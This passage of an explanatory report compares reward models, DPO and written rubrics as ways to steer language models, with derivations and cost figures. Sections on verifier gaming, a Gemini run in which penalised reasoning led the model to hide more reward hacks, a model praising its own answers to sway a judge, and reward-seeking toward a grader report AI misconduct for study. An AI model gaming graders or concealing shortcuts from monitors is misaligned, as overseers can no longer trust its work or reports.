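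People outside the companies have had much less opportunity to check. The Interconnects post called the reward model the one part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never had substantial access to, and asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query theirs. It suggested that the companies might doubt anyone would use such access, or fear that competitors would use it to copy their models. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can probe a closed chatbot for weaknesses but not a private reward model, which its owner may use again to train the next chatbot.

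Researchers can now study public reward models, including the ten that Christian and colleagues examined, but commercial assistants may depend on quite different ones. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins are unusually frank, but readers can't tell from either how the rewards were made. So a company may have a fair amount of control over its model while users and regulators can't see what the company rewards.

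Users have gained control in another way, because RLHF made InstructGPT much better than GPT-3 at following instructions. A user who asks for a short or blunt answer is more likely to get it. OpenAI's quickest remedies for both the flattery and the goblins were also instructions to the model.

This kind of control has limits. Lambert and Calandra describe chat models that refuse harmless requests or always answer in a particular style, and are hard to steer towards a chosen characteristic. An instruction can suppress a habit for one conversation or product without removing it from the model.

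### How much of the loss is due to the reward model?

If people had time to score every answer themselves, training would need no reward model, but some control would still be lost. People would still overlook errors and disagree about what makes a good answer, a thumbs-up signal could still outweigh their judgement, and a habit rewarded in one setting could still spread to others. A learned reward adds to that loss through the network's own errors: errors in inferring people's reasons, values carried over from pretraining, and inaccurate scores for unfamiliar answers. These are serious partly because they are hard to see, since nobody chose them and they may come to light only when a policy has learned to exploit them.

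Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well. A model that imitates examples in which 1% of answers mention goblins will mention them in roughly 1% of its own. If a reward gives such answers an extra 0.1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under the training objective would mention goblins about 7% of the time, and more often with a weaker KL penalty. This happens whether the extra 0.1 comes from a network, a formula or a person. Reinforcement learning is therefore responsible for turning a slight bias in a reward into a noticeable habit, and for the sudden shifts that can follow when developers combine rewards.

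Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning also teaches models to care about pleasing whatever grades them instead of doing the task. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, devised a test for this with OpenAI. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader favoured and what some other authority favoured, such as users or the law. They then tracked whom each version tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose rewards came from automatic checks, and did not find the effect. This result covers only one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward for its own sake.

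Habits seem to spread mostly because of training in general, since they also spread without any reward. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used supervised fine-tuning to strengthen or weaken each of 24 tendencies in a model, then measured how the others changed. They also invited people to forecast the results. The best forecasts scored about 0.3, where 0 would mean no useful information and the highest possible score was 0.85. So forecasters could predict some of the side effects, but not most.

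Filtering the training data doesn't reliably prevent such effects either. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers several reasons why a behaviour can survive when developers remove the examples that display it. One is that mild examples get past the filter, and another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. In research by Anthropic and others, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred only when both models shared the same base model. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that unwanted traits can pass between models in this way even after developers have scrubbed the data. If GPT-5.5 learned about goblins from its predecessors' answers, removing every mention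 of goblins from those answers might not have prevented it.

Earlier training also affects how a model generalises. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the tasks drove the agents' behaviour in these environments. A developer may reward one feature of an answer while the model learns from a more conspicuous feature that appears with it, and a better reward model wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

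On this evidence, the critics are right that a learned reward weakens direct control, but the reward model accounts for only part of what they describe, and it is hard to say how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that discussion of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures behind such changes, and reports that the framework holds up in tests on several training pipelines. A method like this might show how much of the goblin habit came from the Nerdy reward and how much from other pressures in the same training run.

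## Does training without a separate reward model cost less and restore control?

If a separate reward model adds errors of its own, one remedy is to train the policy directly on the comparisons instead. The best-known method is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective and the same model of human choices that RLHF uses.

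### From the RLHF objective to a loss on comparisons

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average, over the policy's answers y, of

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The derivation starts with the policy that does this best. Consider the distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

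r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

If we put this expression for r(y) into the objective, the reference policy cancels and the average becomes

β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The policy π affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

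P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β · log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

DPO puts the policy in training in place of π* and adjusts its parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

This is the ordinary reward model loss, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the policy's *implicit reward*. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which comparisons can't determine anyway.

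Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen answer, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is therefore σ(0.3), or 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

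Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The strength of the update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.43 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The value of β determines how far a preference moves the policy. If 69% of labellers prefer A to B, the fitted margin is 0.8. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 8, so training has to raise the odds of A over B to about 3,000 times their value under the reference policy. With β at 0.5, the odds need to rise only about fivefold.

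### What DPO saves

DPO needs two models in memory, compared with four for PPO. With 7 billion parameters each, the policy takes 112 GB and the frozen reference policy 14 GB, for a total of 126 GB before activations, half of PPO's 252 GB. Reinforcement learning without a critic, such as GRPO, takes 140 GB, so DPO saves only the 14 GB of the frozen reward model over GRPO.

DPO saves more time than memory because it trains on existing answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate any. The three public datasets that Chang and colleagues described together contain 125 million tokens of answers. One pass of DPO over them would take about 15 GPU-hours at the speeds Li and colleagues measured for a 4-billion-parameter policy, or $29 at $2 per GPU-hour. Li and colleagues' PPO run took 388 GPU-hours, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

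Nearly all of this saving comes from dropping reinforcement learning, since fitting a reward model to the same comparisons would take only about 11 GPU-hours. DPO still needs the same human labels, which would cost about $900,000 at the Llama 2 price. DPO would therefore barely reduce the total bill of a team training a small policy on labels it has bought. For a team using free public comparisons, computing may be the main expense, so the saving is a large share of the total.

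### What the original paper claimed

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as stable, effective and computationally lightweight, and said it needs no sampling during fine-tuning and little adjustment of settings. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's.

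The evidence on dialogue is more limited. The researchers couldn't get a public PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had started DPO from, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 answers instead. DPO did about as well or better.

They also claimed that DPO was better than PPO at controlling sentiment. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. PPO must have optimised poorly, because a faulty reward model can't explain that result. But "control" here means reaching a target they had already defined. They didn't claim that DPO makes a target easier to state or its effects easier to predict.

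### Answers outside the data

DPO is suited to comparisons between answers that the reference policy might have written. Public datasets often contain other models' answers, so when Rafailov and colleagues had no matching starting model, they first fine-tuned one on the preferred answers. But DPO training then moves the policy away from the data again. If the policy starts writing answers twice as long as any in the dataset, there is no comparison to correct this, because the loss is computed only on the stored answers. In RLHF, the reward model scores the new answers, though not always correctly, and the KL penalty also applies to them. RLHF can also use prompts that have no compared answers.

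The loss also does not prevent the policy from moving probability to answers outside the data. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −2 and −5 would give the same margin and the same loss as +2 and −1. But the policy would be 0.14 times as likely as the reference policy to write the preferred answer. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which could be better or much worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an extreme case. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also produces them equally often. A policy that produces A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that produces A and B half the time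 each. In a toy problem with a single comparison, DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their training runs and asked whether it was overoptimisation. The later study tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and the two related methods, with seven values of β and GPT-4 as the judge.

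Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. With a weak KL constraint, most of the largest policies peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, and the larger ones held up better. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to the decline. A correction for answer length did not prevent it.

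The preferred answers also became less probable during training. Summaries improved at first as this happened, and their quality fell only once the probability had dropped too far.

A developer can't find the best stopping point from the loss or from how often the policy's implicit reward ranks held-out comparisons correctly. Among models of the same size, the researchers found no clear relation between either measure and the quality of the summaries. DPO therefore needs an independent measure of quality as much as RLHF does.

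### Is the control more direct?

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DPO's use of human preference data "more direct", which accurately describes the route from labels to policy. DPO removes the separate reward model, whose errors the policy could learn to exploit. This also removes a source of unintended values, since a policy built from Gemma, for example, would no longer learn from a reward model built from Llama.

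With direct preference optimisation (DPO), people still can only choose between answers, not state what they want. If labellers overlook invented facts or favour flattery, DPO trains the policy on those mistakes. It also keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that everyone judges answers on the same scale.

DPO also prevents developers from testing a reward model for faults, such as a preference for flattery, before they train a policy on it. They can test DPO's implicit reward in the same way, but only after a policy has learned it, and the result is harder to interpret. The implicit reward measures how much more likely the policy has become to write a particular text, summed over all its tokens, so it mixes any preference for flattery with every other change in the policy's wording.

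Without a separate reward model, developers also lose some ways to adjust the policy, such as changing the balance between several reward models or subtracting a length penalty from the score. With ordinary DPO, they have to change the comparisons or the loss and train the policy again. But retraining is cheap enough to do often. A developer who can try ten versions of a dataset and test each resulting policy may learn more about the effects of the data than one who can afford only a single PPO run. This gives the developer more control, though it comes from trial and error.

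### Why a separate reward model can still help

Studies have repeatedly found that two-stage training, with a separate reward model and fresh answers from the policy, works better than DPO. This is surprising because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and scoring new answers with it adds no information about those preferences. DPO also skips a step in which information could be lost, so one would expect it to do at least as well.

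Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They first proved that both methods end with the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the best solution each time.

They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. One policy was trained with DPO directly on human comparisons. The other was trained in two stages, first fitting a reward model to the same comparisons, then applying DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries the policy wrote for each post. Both policies had the same starting model, loss and settings, and differed only in the training data. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction. The two-stage method could also improve a policy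 already trained with DPO on those comparisons, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for two-stage training's advantage over DPO. Feedback on the policy's current answers might be especially useful, but here it came from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons, so it is unclear what it could add. Keeping the policy closer to the reference policy does not seem to explain the gap, which remained when both methods used the same form of regularisation. The extra answers might be redundant but still make the best policy easier to find, yet nearly tripling the amount of such data hardly changed the win rate. Nor does the advantage seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied comparisons, because two-stage training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model's answers.

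Another possibility is that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Some evidence supports this, since the separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did and picked better summaries in best-of-n. But both started from the same model and used the same data, so this difference also needs explaining.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is easier to learn than producing one. A network can judge routes through a maze once it has learned that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats anything else, but to produce such a route it has to learn which way to turn at every junction. A modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning can then use computing power to find a policy that satisfies the rule. DPO has to find the policy from the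 comparisons alone, with many more candidates to choose from. On this view, the reward model adds no information to the limited set of comparisons, but it allows training to make better use of them.

If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, the researchers first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Two-stage training then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Next they rewarded summaries for overlapping with a particular human-written one, and two-stage training brought no improvement. A network can judge by that standard only if it has learned the human summary, in which case it can simply copy it.

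These results are good evidence but not conclusive. Both tests also changed who or what supplied the preferences, and a two-word summary leaves less room for improvement of any kind. All the experiments used small models on one task, and the researchers say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

### When each method wins

The proof that both methods reach the same policy assumes that both networks are capable enough. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one of them isn't, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training:

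| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't represent it | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF trains the policy on inaccurate scores, a problem DPO avoids. If only the policy is too weak, RLHF can still learn the true reward and find the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best fit the comparisons, which may earn less reward. Training DPO on fresh preferences over the policy's own answers may still leave it behind RLHF, but can beat both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward model and policy share the same limitations.

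If the reward model and the policy are networks of equal size, the policy is more likely to be the weaker one, because the reward model only has to score finished answers. The policy has to choose each token according to how well answers that begin that way tend to score, which depends on the answers the reference policy tends to produce as well as on the reward.

The same difference affects how many comparisons each method needs. Shi and colleagues studied a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink roughly in proportion to k · log(d)/n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward can shrink no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k · log(d) is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

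This advantage depends on a fitting method that is impractical for large problems. For a practical method, Shi and colleagues proved only that the error shrinks with the square root of k · log(d)/n. That rate is too slow to guarantee an advantage when n is large enough for their lower limit on DPO's error to apply.

Their experiments with GPT-2-large matched the table. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers. Separate reward models also learned preferences about helpfulness and safety more efficiently than DPO's implicit rewards when trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun similarly advise, based on this line of research, that an explicit reward model makes sense when comparisons are scarce and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well.

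### Judging newly written answers

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how well each kind of reward ranks answers that nobody has compared. They trained separate reward models and DPO policies from the same Pythia models on the same comparisons, labelled by a larger "gold" reward model. They then generated between 2 and 16 new answers to each test prompt and used each model to pick the best and worst. The separate reward model was more accurate for every number of answers, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones.

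A further test, in which the researchers flipped preference labels at random, suggests why. DPO's implicit reward could memorise the flipped labels, while the separate reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. The implicit reward is flexible enough to fit noise, perhaps because it uses the whole layer that produces next-token probabilities, whereas a reward model's final layer outputs only one number.

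Zhang and colleagues used this finding to improve DPO without generating new answers. Their method, DP3O, fits a reward model and then runs DPO on the original pairs, but replaces each recorded choice with a weighted average of that choice and the reward model's prediction. If the two are weighted equally and the reward model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of being preferred, the target becomes 80% instead of 100%. The policy therefore learns less from doubtful preferences.

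They compared this with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers in each of three rounds and the reward model picks the pairs to train on. The table gives win rates, as judged by the gold model, for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over comparisons with the base model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Win rate, original labels (%) | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped (%) | Win rate, 45% flipped (%) |
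|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With the original labels, a separate reward model helped even when the policy wrote no new answers, so new answers can't account for the whole advantage of two-stage training. They do seem to account for part of it, because DP3O was almost five points behind iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller with larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat ability that corrects for length, DP3O raised the win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama-3-8B.

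The last column shows the risk of relying on a separate reward model. Labels with 45% flipped are close to random, and a reward model fitted to them often ranks the worse answer higher. Iterative DPO treated each of those rankings as certain and repeated the process for three rounds, which left the policy far worse than plain DPO did.

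## Does writing the reward down as rules or rubrics restore control?

A learned reward model and DPO both infer what people want from their choices. A developer can instead write the standard down as a program that checks answers, a set of general principles, or a rubric for each prompt. People can then read, debate and edit the standard. Unless it is a program, something still has to interpret it, usually another language model.

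### Programs, principles and rubrics

A program is the most explicit kind of reward. It can check maths answers, test code or count the words in a summary. To change a word limit from 200 to 150, a developer edits one number. But a program can't check most of what people want from an open-ended answer, and it can reward the wrong behaviour even on a checkable task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to work out a general rule from examples, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. After reinforcement learning, they listed the direction of each train instead. The program accepted these lists because it tested only whether the directions were right.

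Developers tried written principles for qualities that no program could check. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compared pairs of answers according to principles such as preferring the less harmful one. Anthropic then trained a reward model on those comparisons. People wrote the principles, but the policy was still trained on a learned score, so changing a principle meant having a language model redo the comparisons and then retraining the reward model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 made more of the score explicit. A language model checked whether answers to unsafe requests had specific features, such as a brief apology or a judgemental tone. OpenAI then added a weighted sum of the results to the score from an ordinary reward model.

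Rubrics go further by listing criteria for a single prompt. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), each criterion has a weight, and a language model decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. The reward is then

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and lowers the score of any answer that has it.

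### Changing one weight

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses calm, plain language | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |

Answer A scores 8/10 (0.80) and answer B scores 7/10 (0.70). If the developer decides that medical advice matters more and raises the last weight from 2 to 4, the positive weights add up to 12. B then moves ahead with 9/12 (0.75), while A scores 8/12 (0.67). The edit takes seconds, needs no new labels and leaves the judge unchanged. The developer also knows in advance which answers will gain from it.

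With a learned scalar reward, the developer would need to collect new comparisons in which advice about seeing a doctor conflicts with other qualities, then retrain and retest the reward model. If 1,500 comparisons were enough, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' corrections, they would cost about $8,550 at the Llama 2 price. Retraining on them might also change scores that the developer wanted to keep.

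With either kind of reward, the policy changes only after further training. Rubrics make it much easier for developers to state what they want, but developers still have to find out whether the judge applies the rubric faithfully and what the policy learns from it.

### How well do rubrics score answers?

Readable criteria would be of little use if they ranked answers much less accurately than a learned reward model. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested their accuracy using Auto-Rubric, a method that extracts criteria from human comparisons. For each comparison, a language model proposed criteria that might explain the labeller's choice. A judge applied them to the same two answers, and if it picked the wrong one, the language model revised the criteria, up to ten times. The researchers then kept only the criteria that added something new. After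 70 comparisons, which would cost about $400 at the Llama 2 price, further comparisons mostly produced criteria that repeated earlier ones.

With the resulting rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 on RewardBench 2, up from 74.4 without it. Much of the gain didn't depend on the new method, because a judging prompt that experts had written for another benchmark raised the score to 78.9. A Skywork reward model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2, but another Skywork reward model, built from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.5.

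In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes new criteria for every pair of answers. It first lists the differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria about them, following a fixed general guideline. It marks each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which answer is better, and a program calculates the weighted average. With Qwen3-235B as judge, the system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best open scalar reward model in the comparison. That reward model has 8 billion parameters, while the judge has 235 billion and uses 22 billion of them for each token. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the system averaged 82.6, which was below the best reward model but five points above the reward model built from Qwen3-8B.

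Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy with each kind of reward. It averaged 71.3 on five tests with the rubrics and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Nearly three quarters of the net gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

Weng, Hu and colleagues fix the criteria before training starts (*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, 2026). GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another model writes small programs to check explicit requirements such as length or format. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and also gives the answer an overall mark out of ten. The reward combines the rubric score, the overall mark and the program results.

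They used this combined reward to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and compared it with one trained on a Skywork reward model, using the same prompts and settings. The average score on three tests rose from 40.3 to 49.9 with the combined reward and to 44.2 with Skywork. Most of the difference came from tests of following precise instructions. On WritingBench, the combined reward reached 59.3 and Skywork 58.7, so the learned reward model did almost as well on writing, the task that is hardest to reduce to a list of criteria.

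Most of these results depend on automatic scoring or language models as judges. Weng and colleagues also asked three people without expert training to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, but they treat this only as a sanity check because it was too small for statistical conclusions.

### Criteria that change during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a policy will do. Rezaei and colleagues therefore added criteria while training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt, they compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. They used a language model to find differences that the rubric didn't cover and turn them into new criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates. The table shows results for general prompts. For the last row, the comparison answers came from the policy as it was just before each update.

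| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubrics written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubrics written by people, plus new criteria | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

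The new criteria raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by more than eight points over fixed human-written rubrics. After correcting for length, the gain was only 2.4 points, and the fixed rubrics did no better than the starting model. Writing the reward down evidently didn't stop the policy from raising its win rate with longer answers. Favouring length was also the best-documented fault of learned reward models.

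The method also shifts some control from people to a language model. People wrote the original criteria, but the model wrote the new ones and chose their weights, and training used them immediately. A developer can read them afterwards, but nobody is likely to read them all, because every prompt gets new criteria at every step.

### The judge has standards of its own

A rubric affects training only through the way a judge model applies it. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on individual criteria for answers to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the verdicts of several language models. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones. The judges were useful but made many mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit. In earlier work that Rezaei and colleagues cite, a policy began to praise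 its own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often accepted this praise.

The judge's own training also influences its verdicts, as pretraining influences a learned reward model's scores. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 86.7 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 86.9 with the one Xie and colleagues extracted from human comparisons. The rubric added very little to the unwritten standards the model was already using to rank answers. Lai and colleagues found that judges can be right for unsound reasons, so a judge may also cite a criterion that played no part in its verdict.

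Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, tested how much individual criteria matter by randomly deleting a few from the rubrics in a training set and retraining a judge on the rest. The judge's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points, and they conclude that many machine-written criteria are redundant. A developer who deletes a criterion may therefore see almost no effect, because other criteria overlap with it. However, the training labels stayed the same, so the judge could still learn the right preferences from them.

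Changing the text can matter a great deal when the judge has no further training. Jia and colleagues improved their general guideline through an automated search, in which a language model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the researchers kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human comparisons. With the same judge and prompt, the original guideline scored 85.4 on RewardBench 2 and the improved one 90.7. Jia and colleagues needed the search and the human comparisons to find out which wording worked, so a person who edits the guideline by hand can't be sure that the result will be better.

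### What a list leaves out

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that meets this criterion gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or helpfully points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

They also worked out how much such omissions can distort training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria people care about, and the rubric includes only some of them. Then

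error in the training direction ≤ G · W

W is the total weight of the missing criteria, counting negative weights as positive. G measures how sensitive the probabilities of the policy's answers are to its parameters. In each update, an answer's influence is its reward times the direction that would make the answer more probable, so the error in the average update comes only from the missing part of the reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that error is at most the typical size of the direction, G, times the typical size of the missing part, which can't exceed W. A rubric that omits only minor criteria therefore gives nearly the right average update.

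The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that quality is a sum of separate criteria. The second assumption often fails for subjective tasks. A story can have a vivid setting, a clear plot and natural dialogue without being good, and a joke may work because it breaks a rule. Weng and colleagues found that criteria judged one at a time miss some of what makes an answer good as a whole. Using one judge, they scored RewardBench 2 in four ways:

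| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 |
| Overall mark only | 80.0 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 |
| Rubric, overall mark and programs | 85.1 |

The rubric alone did worse than an overall mark given without specified criteria. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, but it put an opaque number back into the reward. The overall mark had the same weight as the rubric in this test, so a developer who changed the criteria would change only part of the reward. When Weng and colleagues trained policies, they gradually reduced the overall mark's weight.

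Training on a written standard can also produce behaviour that the standard doesn't specify. Policies trained with the Open Rubric System expressed more emotion and took clearer positions than policies trained with a scalar reward model. Jia and colleagues welcome this as an emergent "personality" and compare it to the unplanned appearance of self-correction in reasoning models, but another developer might prefer the more neutral assistant.

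### What the judging costs

Jia and colleagues' training run gives an idea of what a judge costs when it writes its own criteria and verdicts. They ran the judge on 128 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A typical training step took 47.7 minutes:

| Part of the step | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 33% |
| Scoring them with the judge | 45% |
| Updating the policy | 13% |
| Other work | 9% |

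The whole run lasted about 123 hours, so the judge alone took up about 15,700 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $31,000, or the price of about 5,500 human comparisons at the Llama 2 rate. Jia and colleagues say the judge adds little to the training time compared with a scalar reward model, because it can score some answers while the policy is still writing others. This overlap saves time but doesn't reduce the number of GPUs the judge needs.

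The system picks one answer from each group at random and has the judge compare the rest with it. For eight answers, this takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. Smaller judges need less computing but are less reliable on some tasks. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the system scored only 26.9% on the precise instructions part of RewardBench 2. Xie and colleagues took several verdicts on each comparison and used the majority, which improves accuracy but multiplies the computing.

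Good rubrics also take human work. The training prompts that Rezaei and colleagues used came with 49,082 human-written criteria, which would have taken about 1,600 hours to write at two minutes each. Rubrics written by a language model cost less but produced worse policies on seven of nine measures. Weng and colleagues limit the expense by writing each rubric once and reusing it for every answer to that prompt. The quality of the rubric writer still matters, since their rubric-only score on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.0 to 75.0 when they replaced GPT-5 with an open model.

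### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Even a simple rule set by hand can have unintended effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised reward hacks, which are shortcuts that let a model score highly without doing the task properly. The penalty also accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer.

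Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

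So the penalty reduced the model's mentions of shortcuts more than its use of them, which made the remaining shortcuts harder for people to find. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the misplaced penalty caused the change. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. But Google's mistake was where it applied the penalty, and a more readable rule wouldn't have prevented that. Like the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins, the penalty changed behaviour beyond where its designers intended.

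### Models that aim at the grader

A policy could also learn to do what its grader rewards instead of its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

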